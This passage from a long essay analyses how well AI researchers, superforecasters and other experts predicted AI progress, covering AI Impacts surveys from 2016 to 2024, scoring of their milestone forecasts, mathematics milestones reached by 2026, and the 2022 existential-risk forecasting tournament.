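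The instructions also differed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. This could account for a 75-year gap only if the other group expected a disaster that would hold back research for generations and noticed that their question didn't rule it out. The paper reaches no conclusion about the cause. The gap exceeded sixty years in each of the survey's first three rounds, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

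If respondents misread "task", better wording could fix the survey, and the date for occupations is more relevant to AGI. If the gap is purely a framing effect, respondents had no settled view for any wording to uncover. A larger sample wouldn't help then, because averaging doesn't remove an error that a question causes in everyone who reads it.

### Other ways of combining the answers

The answers were so scattered that the method of combining them could also affect the overall forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested several methods on the 2023 survey, which the organisers had analysed in the same way as the 2016 one.

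The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with curves that pass through all three points. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points, and in more than 15% of cases it fitted very badly. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%.

Replacing the mean with the median mattered more. The median forecast starts lower than the mean and finishes higher, as it does for Ana, Ben and Cal. A few people who are sure that AI will come soon pull the mean up in the early years, and a few who doubt it will come at all pull it down later. For full automation, the probabilities people gave for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so a mean around the middle represents hardly anyone's view. Adamczewski had very low confidence that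 the median was the better choice, and used it mainly because it gives the same result whether you combine probabilities or years.

The boldest change was to pool the questions about tasks and occupations and give them equal weight.

| Answers from 2023 | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
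| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The published forecast gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116. The pooled forecast reaches 80% earlier than either separate forecast because it uses the median, not because of anything respondents believed about the two questions together.

Adamczewski pooled the two forecasts because readers had been choosing the date they preferred. Of 20 papers citing the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one forecast; six gave only the date for HLMI, and one also gave the later date. A single figure would prevent such selection. The pooled date, 2073, is a sensible average if the two questions are versions of the same one, but if respondents understood them as different events, it is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski would prefer people not to quote a single year, and suggests saying that experts give full automation of tasks or jobs a 20% chance by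 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Those figures still leave out a lot of disagreement, since the middle half of respondents gave anything from 1% to 60% for 2048.

The method of combining the 2016 forecasts makes little difference to the even-chance year for HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* took the median of the fitted curves' shapes and scales instead of averaging probabilities, and got 2058 instead of 2061. That three-year difference is small next to the 75 years between the results for the two wordings.

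### Criticisms and Grace's replies

Critics of the later rounds mostly objected to the questions about human extinction, but several of their points also apply to the forecast dates. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked people to assume HLMI would eventually be built. If others refused for the same reason, the survey lost sceptics. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspected that surveys like this attract junior people with less email to answer, and the 2016 figures on citations and seniority support this.

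Grace replied in October 2025 that people who decline because of their opinions exist but are probably few. Of the 12 people who explained why they had turned down the 2024 round, two objected to what such research might lead to. She also looked at respondents to the 2023 round who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had little reason to seek out the survey. Their median probability of human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents. That is good evidence that worried people didn't produce the extinction result, but it doesn't test the forecast dates. In her data, people who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond in 2023 and expected HLMI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier year.

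Other critics pointed to the organisers' connections. The 2016 survey was supported by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, all of which had an interest in AI's long-term risks. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies campaigns about AI safety, said that some in the field were uneasy about letting effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding, set the agenda. Grace replied that she has little reason to please any funder because money for such surveys is easy to find. She added that much of the money goes to respondents, to reduce bias. In 2022 she sent out invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she said this wasn't a careful experiment.

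These replies address slanted samples and dishonest analysis, but they don't fully answer Dietterich's objection to the choice of questions, which organisers can bias without meaning to. However, the organisers' choices mostly pushed the forecast dates later, making the results less alarming. Compared with earlier polls, they used a stricter definition of HLMI and added a question format that produces later dates and a question about occupations that produces much later ones.

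The most damaging criticism is that the respondents were guessing. Dietterich doubted that most of them had done any careful analysis, and noted that nobody had asked them to support their answers. Grace had conceded much of this in 2018. She thought people were probably "barely giving it any thought", since they had 12 minutes for the whole survey. She called a direct question about the date "probably pretty uninformative" and wanted forecasters to give the answers much less weight. In the 2016 survey, a third of those asked said they had previously thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive.

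In 2025 she defended asking researchers for forecasts anyway. She argued that governments deciding whether to hurry or restrain a technology already rely on guesses about its future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated ones of whoever makes the decision. But she listed the inconsistency of experts' predictions first among the survey's limitations, and wrote that readers should treat the forecasts as "rough estimates" that call for more thorough analysis. Her argument justifies consulting AI researchers when nothing better is available, but not planning around the 2061 forecast.

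She told Wiblin and Harris that if AGI were only a few years away, she would expect many more researchers to give near dates, and their answers to different wordings of the question to start agreeing. The survey was therefore some evidence in 2016 against AGI by about 2020. She preferred to forecast anything later by extending measured trends, such as the falling price of computing. When asked who might know more than the machine learning authors, she named experts in forecasting and in the history of technology, but she wasn't sure they would do any better.

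## How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Nobody could yet check the 2016 dates for HLMI, but Grace and colleagues expected the milestones due within a decade to provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". That decade ended in mid-2026. Those who have scored the forecasts so far used the published medians, so they tested the group rather than any individual.

### A Brier score of 0.21

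Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had reached ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21.

Levermore used answers from the half of the sample who had named the years by which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, but "feasible" meant achievable within a year, so he used the forecasts for five and a half years out and allowed laboratories another year to do the task. He rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%. For example, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python programs within three years and a 50% chance within ten, so he counted that forecast as 10%. Four forecasts were still below 10% at five and a half years, and he rounded those up to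 10%.

| Forecast counted as | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 | Share of the total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 74% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 26% |
| 90% (poker) | 1 | 1 | Under 1% |

A score of 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. It is no better than the score from giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that were actually met (ten out of 32). Nobody could have known that figure in 2016, so the comparison is harsh, but it shows how poorly the forecasts separated the milestones that were close from the ones that weren't. By the decomposition that Kolassa describes, telling likely events from unlikely ones improved the respondents' score by 0.021, while poor calibration worsened it by 0.018. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from poker.

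Levermore was more impressed, because every alternative he tried did worse. The respondents would have scored 0.26 (0.27 elsewhere in his post) if they had expected each milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each one sooner by the same factor, so they seem to have had the overall pace about right. But their advantage may be smaller than he reported. His rounding rule, applied to the published medians, reproduces their actual score of 0.21 but gives only about 0.24 and 0.25 for the two shifts. He also shuffled the dates among the milestones and got 0.31, but he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

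He thought that rounding down had penalised the respondents unfairly, but the rounding made little difference. Drawing a straight line between each pair of answers gives a probability of 0.22 at five and a half years.

The verdicts on individual milestones matter more, and Levermore admitted that they were somewhat subjective. He first published a score of 0.19, but within two days he changed his verdicts on two milestones: beating the best players at *StarCraft*, and explaining a program's moves in a game to a layman. The forecast for *StarCraft* counted as 50%, which affects the score equally whether or not the milestone was met, so the whole change in the score must have come from the other milestone.

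Commenters on the forum version of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, had a similar argument over whether ChatGPT could already write a history essay that earned high grades. One reader had it write about whaling and the industrial revolution and sent the essay to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. Levermore left the milestone as unmet, although he thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released two weeks after his post, would meet it. Counting it as met would raise the score to 0.24 and remove most of the lead over always answering 50%. He was 90% confident that the true number of milestones reached was between 7 and 15. If the doubtful milestones all counted as 10%, the score could range from 0.14 to 0.34.

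### The right total from the wrong milestones

Alexander went through the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. He counted the history essay as reached, which brought the total to eleven, and called the respondents' accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median year and six later, though his table seems to show seven or eight that were late. Only one milestone, beating the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds*, had not been reached by the year in which the respondents were 90% sure it would be.

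The respondents were about right on the total number of milestones reached because they were too optimistic about one group of tasks and too pessimistic about another. Nine milestones had median forecasts of 2022 or earlier. AI reached the poker milestone on time and three others within about a year of the forecast, but it had still not managed the remaining five: folding laundry, phone banking, *StarCraft*, *Angry Birds*, and learning half of all Atari games in twenty minutes. The six milestones it reached early all had median forecasts of 2026, and they involved language, speech, code or video. Levermore also found faster progress than forecast in writing and coding and slower progress in games and robotics.

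Alexander's favourite example was the history essay. The median year was 2023, and he doubted that journalists, technology executives or history teachers would have guessed it in 2016. But that median came from the half of the sample who were asked to name years. The other half, who gave probabilities for fixed years, put the chance of such an essay at only 25% by 2026 and 50% by 2036, which made their forecast more than a decade too late. Since the organisers had split the sample at random, the accuracy of the 2023 median depended heavily on the wording of the question.

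### The milestones by December 2026

The table below gives both halves' forecasts for twelve of the milestones. For tasks that were overdue when Alexander checked, it gives their status at that time, which is enough to show that the median year was too early.

| Milestone | Median year | Other half's chance by 2026 | Reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | 2019 | The program Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series champion |
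| Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 90% | Late | Unmet in June 2023, according to Alexander |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 50% | 2021 | Alexander |
| Beat the best players at *StarCraft 2* from video of the screen | 2021 | 70% | Late | Unmet in June 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 2021–22 | 55% | Late | Unmet in June 2023 |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 25% | 2023 | Alexander; Levermore thought GPT-4 could do it |
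| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 50% | 2021 | Both scorers agree |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 50% | 2021 | Both scorers agree |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 65% | 2022 | Both scorers agree |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 40% | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | 2025 | DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 |
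| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 5% | 2026 | Hundreds of open problems solved |

Levermore couldn't score the forecasts in the third column because their first deadline was still three years away. AI Impacts published median probabilities for all 32 milestones, which add up to about 13 milestones expected by mid-2026. AI had reached at least 13 by then, counting the eleven on Alexander's list and the two in mathematics. It has probably also reached some of the other 19 since Alexander's check, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur, which would make the forecast total somewhat too low.

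The respondents were again much worse at predicting which milestones would be met. On average, they had given the 13 a 42% chance and the other 19 a 40% chance. That gap will widen or reverse as people settle the remaining verdicts, but two of the biggest errors, on *Angry Birds* and publishable mathematics, won't change. The respondents thought AI was eighteen times as likely to succeed at the game within ten years as to produce the mathematics.

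Physical tasks explain part of the forecasts' optimism. At a time when robots could do little outside a factory, the respondents expected them to do laundry, assemble any Lego set and run a five-kilometre race against the best humans within about a decade. Brooks's more cautious dates for household robots have held up better. The late game milestones are harder to attribute to limits in the technology. AlphaStar had beaten a *StarCraft* professional in 2018, but the milestone required a program to beat the very best players while seeing only what they saw on the screen. A laboratory might have met that condition if it had kept trying. "Feasible" was supposed to include tasks that were possible but that nobody had bothered with, and the scorers could not observe whether a task was possible if nobody had tried it.

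### Mathematics

The Putnam is an annual contest for university students in North America, with twelve problems so hard that many entrants score close to zero. In 2016 the respondents who named years gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants by 2031 and an even chance by 2051. They gave an even chance by 2066 for the other, harder milestone, which required AI to prove theorems fit for the top journals "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Averaging in answers from the other half of respondents moved the two even-chance dates to 2050 and 2059.

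The Chinese company DeepSeek passed the first of these in November 2025, when its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. The best human score was 90. The 2016 forecast put this about 25 years too late. A 5% forecast for something that happens receives a Brier penalty of 0.90, close to the maximum of 1.

The second followed in less than a year. In October, Todd (2026) wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seemed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem the month before, though validating the result could take several years. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann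 hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

If the theorem milestone counts as met, the forecast was 33 to 40 years too late, depending on which version of the median one uses. A strict judge could refuse to count it, because other people posed the problems that AI solved, and the 2016 wording required the AI to think of the theorems too. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also wasn't fully autonomous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But most papers in top journals prove things far easier than the Riemann hypothesis, and a system that settles hundreds of open problems can almost certainly state and prove some respectable theorems of its own.

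More recent respondents did no better on the hardest problems. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, researchers' median forecast for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 23 months after the survey. A 2025 panel of 339 specialists from industry, universities and policy was closer. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median panelist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This date isn't directly comparable with the survey's, because substantial help is a lower bar and the panelists had seen another year of progress.

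Todd, who had expected faster progress than most forecasters, gave a Millennium solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The 2016 respondents seem to have assumed such a gap too, since they placed publishable theorems 9 to 15 years after the Putnam. Todd also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers. He forecast that AI would solve 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had solved 94% by September 2026.

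One plausible reason for the error is that people judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for a person. Almost anyone can fold a shirt and almost nobody can win the Putnam, which may be why researchers forecast 2021 for laundry and 2051 for the Putnam. Early AI researchers made a similar mistake about chess. It was also easy to overlook in 2016 that computers can check formal proofs, so a system can learn mathematics from millions of its own attempts without a human marking them. A robot learning to fold shirts gets feedback much more slowly.

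### How researchers revised their dates

Researchers changed their forecasts for HLMI very little until 2023.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060, under an easier definition | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Baobao Zhang, one of the 2016 organisers, led the 2019 survey with new colleagues. They approached authors from the same two conferences, but *Forecasting AI Progress* defines HLMI as machines that can collectively do "almost all economically relevant tasks", whereas the 2016 definition required every task. The easier threshold should have produced an earlier date, but the year hardly changed, so the 2019 respondents may have been slightly less optimistic than those of 2016. The people who answered both surveys also gave a later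 date in 2019.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) returned to the original wording in almost every question, because Zhang's changes made much of the 2019 data hard to compare. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported a combined date of 2059, which a later analysis put at 2060. She described the timeline as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date was only two years earlier. The date for full automation moved 26 years later, which is inconsistent with the earlier combined date if the two questions are about nearly the same event.

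Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Some of this could reflect a different sample, because the organisers had gone from two publication venues to six, but the new respondents would have to be very unusual to explain such large shifts in both dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

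AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median forecast for AI solving a Millennium-type problem was 2054, even though respondents had already watched language models improve for two years. AI solved one less than two years after the survey.

### Learning from evidence or trailing behind it

Forecasters who use everything they know shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise a forecast. If they expect to move the date earlier next year, they already have a reason to move it now. Large revisions meet this standard if they follow real surprises and later revisions don't keep going in the same direction.

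The timing of the 2023 revision counts against the researchers. On Metaculus, the forecasting website, the date for a general AI moved sharply earlier in April 2022, when Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model similar to its predecessors but larger. Alexander found that many forecasters there took PaLM as confirmation that bigger models would keep getting better. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then barely moved the Metaculus date. The machine learning researchers answered their survey between June and August 2022, after the PaLM paper had come out in their own field, and still gave a date of about 2060, which they revised only after there was a product that everyone could use. The Metaculus forecasters were inconsistent too. After GPT-3, an earlier language model, they had cut about 20 years from their date and then put 15 of them back for no clear reason.

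Alexander's more damaging evidence is that respondents to the 2022 survey gave future dates for milestones AI had already passed. The organisers had kept the old list, which included several of these. Respondents predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus, and would write simple Python programs in 2025, four years after the scorers thought it had done so. Perhaps they assumed that AI had not yet reached any milestone on the list. To test this, Alexander looked at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. Respondents' median forecasts for these ranged from four to ten years, much the same as for any other hard task.

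He also reports that nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 panel expected and none came late. None could have been late yet, because the panel's earliest median year was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. The early arrivals are still informative, since respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. The order in which respondents expected milestones to arrive had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

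Alexander suspected that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for an easy, medium or hard problem, and give the same wait whenever someone asks. A respondent who did this in both 2016 and 2022 would have given dates six years later in 2022. The median milestone moved three years later, half that amount. Repeating the same wait can be reasonable. Robots had made less progress than the 2016 respondents expected, so moving the laundry milestone from 2021 to 2027 was a sensible correction.

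The respondents' forecasts for mathematics improved between 2016 and 2022. They moved their date for the Putnam from 2051 to 2027, which was only about two years too late, and their date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. It is odd that the same population missed the poker result. One explanation is that machine learning authors follow progress near their own work closely and know little about the rest of AI. If so, a median over the whole field reflects general reputation more than expertise.

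Since then, the forecasting errors that can be checked have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. In spring 2026, specialists' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Todd notes that AI had reached three hours by April. Stephanie Chan, who has been an AI researcher for ten years, describes being surprised every few months "no matter how often I update my predictions", in a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies. The pattern is exaggerated because forecasts for future years can so far only have proved too slow. But people who notice that they are repeatedly surprised in the same direction have a reason to make a larger correction, and by late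 2024 researchers still hadn't done so for mathematics.

### From milestones to AGI

Levermore thought the 2016 respondents' record should make sceptics trust their long-range dates slightly more. He admitted he had found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades.

Only three of the 32 milestones had a median forecast more than twenty years away: the Putnam, publishable theorems, and a *New York Times* bestseller. These forecasts are the most like the one for HLMI, which was 45 years away, and AI reached the two mathematical ones within eleven years. The organisers fixed the list of milestones in 2016, so it wasn't chosen afterwards to make the forecasts look too late. It is still thin evidence about the HLMI forecast, because the same kind of system achieved both mathematical milestones, which makes them closer to one observation than two, and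 because few jobs offer such a clear way to check an answer.

A good total on near-term milestones also does not show that the HLMI forecast was accurate. In a total, a language task that arrives early offsets a robot that arrives late. HLMI in the 2016 sense requires every task, so its date depends on whichever one comes last. If laundry and other physical work keep lagging, the forecast date could still prove too early, even though AI has beaten most forecasts about intellectual work. If AGI instead means the full range of intellectual work, the same record suggests that a date around 2060 was much too late.

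The respondents also forecast the automation of their own occupation, which covers a wide range of intellectual work and which they know better than any other. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median respondent in 2023 gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The same survey's forecast for HLMI was a 25% chance by the early 2030s, even though HLMI includes that job. By July 2026, the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. People at those companies may be overestimating their own projects, as AGI researchers perhaps did in the earlier polls, but they still have seven years to automate AI research before 2033.

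## Superforecasters against AI specialists: the test of including outsiders

Grace suggested in 2018 that experts in forecasting might know more than machine learning researchers about when AGI would arrive. A 2022 tournament, which finished a month before ChatGPT came out, asked superforecasters and specialists the same questions. The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

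### The argument over outsiders

Most of the case for outsiders in the 2010s came from Philip Tetlock's research. His 2005 book reported that political experts forecast no better than newspaper readers, and a later contest on world events showed that some amateurs forecast very well. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the contest. The team trained volunteers to reason about probability, had them share information in groups, and moved the most accurate 2%, the superforecasters, into elite groups. Tetlock made the superforecasters famous in a 2015 book. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for regular participants' combined forecasts (lower is better).

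So people can forecast well without being specialists. But the superforecasters had beaten other volunteers, which doesn't show that forecasting skill can replace knowledge of a subject. They had also answered precise questions about the near future, such as whether a country would enter a recession within a year. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an automated forecasting system, warns that specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field, and that superforecasters' skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

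Outsiders also have less at stake. An AI researcher's date for AGI can attract money or ridicule, while superforecasters earn their reputation on many subjects and gain little from any particular date. The date also depends partly on non-technical questions. AGI could come later if governments restrict it or investors lose patience, and some definitions require machines to be cheaper than people, so prices matter too. Rose Hadshar reports, in a summary written with the organisers of the 2022 tournament, that one team's discussion of AGI included whether a war would halt progress or start an arms race, which a programmer has no special advantage in judging.

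The main argument against outsiders is that they may hear about a technical advance late, or not see why it matters. They are then likely to fall back on the history of AI, which is full of forecasts that predicted advances too soon. Relying on past cases is much of what makes superforecasters accurate about politics, but it can mislead them when a field's methods have just changed. Dreyfus had shown that an outsider could notice what AI researchers missed, but one memorable success is weak evidence about outsiders in general.

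Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had already asked generalists to forecast progress in his own field. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a contest from August 2021 with $5,000 in prizes for each question. The forecasters, recruited through the commercial platform Hypermind, predicted that the best AI score on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by 30 June 2022. That day, researchers published a score of 50.3% by the model Minerva. If they had published a day later, the forecast would have been slightly too high.

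Steinhardt thought that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. Steinhardt himself had been surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025. But he had no recorded forecasts from other researchers, so his comparison was a guess.

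### The 2022 tournament

*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for new kinds of forecasting tournaments, argued that debates about the distant future stall because "we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims". The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock works with, ran such a tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 59 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The institute's posts list 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered its questions about AI risk, so the two numbers must be swapped. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

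Participants first forecast alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and specialists in separate online groups, and later merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded good explanations.

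The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the more distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's answers. Superforecasters scored higher, but Hadshar points out that they were better only at predicting other superforecasters, and that both groups predicted the specialists equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their higher scores may show only that they know each other's views.

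The specialists were also an unusual sample. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote, "I didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", although he met only a small fraction of the participants. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account, which says the organisers seemed to have chosen experts for their respectable publications on catastrophic risks. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting and 51% dropped out, compared with 9% and 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore compared superforecasters mostly with people who study AI's dangers, and gives little evidence of how the researchers surveyed in 2016 would have done.

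Few participants answered the questions about AGI. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Another was about "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play.

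| Forecast in October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Number answering about Bostrom | 27 to 32 | 5 |
| Even chance of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Number answering about advanced AI | 32 to 34 | 9 |

The median of five people's answers is very fragile, and a survey after the tournament produced lower forecasts. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world just as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median AI specialist 20%. Both figures are lower than the same group's forecast for Bostrom's announcement by 2050. Some of the difference is due to the stricter definition, and more people answered the later survey (78 superforecasters and 23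 specialists). Still, superforecasters' answers seem to depend heavily on how a question defines AGI, as machine learning authors' answers did, and the definition mattered more than whether the person answering was an outsider.

### A debate that changed few minds

The organisers had hoped that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement would produce better forecasts than either group would make alone. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when no outcome was likely to embarrass them soon.

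According to McCluskey, many superforecasters suspected that the latest progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The teams' written explanations, which Hadshar collected, contain the same argument. One team contrasted members who projected from the newest models with those who stressed that AI had been around for about 75 years, "with many optimistic predictions". Another noted that machine learning had recently reached milestones faster than expected. Superforecasters therefore had evidence of faster progress, but many gave the older record more weight.

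The format hindered discussion. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and one of them recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. The organisers also asked each participant to consider at least 15 questions. McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

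Discussion could also make forecasts worse. On a question about computing in 2030, the experts started much higher than the superforecasters, but after the groups talked, the experts lowered their forecasts by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. The experts probably moved in the wrong direction. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten noted a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, already above the superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024.

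### The scores on 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (apparently counting each date separately) had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance.

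Outsiders without a forecasting record did far worse. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. When the organisers surveyed the public about the risk of human extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The superforecasters' results therefore don't support polling outsiders in general, such as the website readers Walsh polled.

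But individual superforecasters and specialists also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so cautious forecasters had an advantage. AI was the exception, and the institute gives four results for it. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

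| What AI had achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** | |

The averages are correct for these four figures. The figures for the tests are presumably the probabilities that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster is surprised in both directions equally often, so over many questions these probabilities should average about 50%. Both groups averaged well below that, and the superforecasters were much further below it.

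Participants forecast the year when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists had given a 8.6% chance of this happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. If the forecasts are scored as answers to a yes-or-no question about that date, the specialists' Brier penalty is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' is 0.95. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so on this scale both groups failed badly and the gap between them looks small.

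Comparing the probabilities themselves makes the gap look larger. The specialists thought the gold medal 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should favour the specialists by 3.7 to 1 after seeing that result. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so multiplying their ratios as if they were independent, which gives about 65 to 1, overstates the evidence. The combined odds should be much closer to 3 to 1.

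Even those odds might not reflect knowledge of AI. The specialists in climate technology had also expected more progress than the superforecasters, but progress was slower than either group expected. The specialists thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. If people tend to enter fields they are hopeful about, specialists will look well informed whenever their field happens to move quickly, as AI did.

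There is some evidence that knowledge mattered. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) examined the MATH forecasts from the tournament's first stage, made around July 2022, about when Minerva scored 50%. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score would pass 55% by 2024. The AI specialists' forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised theirs later in the tournament. Critics of outsiders would predict this kind of mistake, but contact with insiders can correct it.

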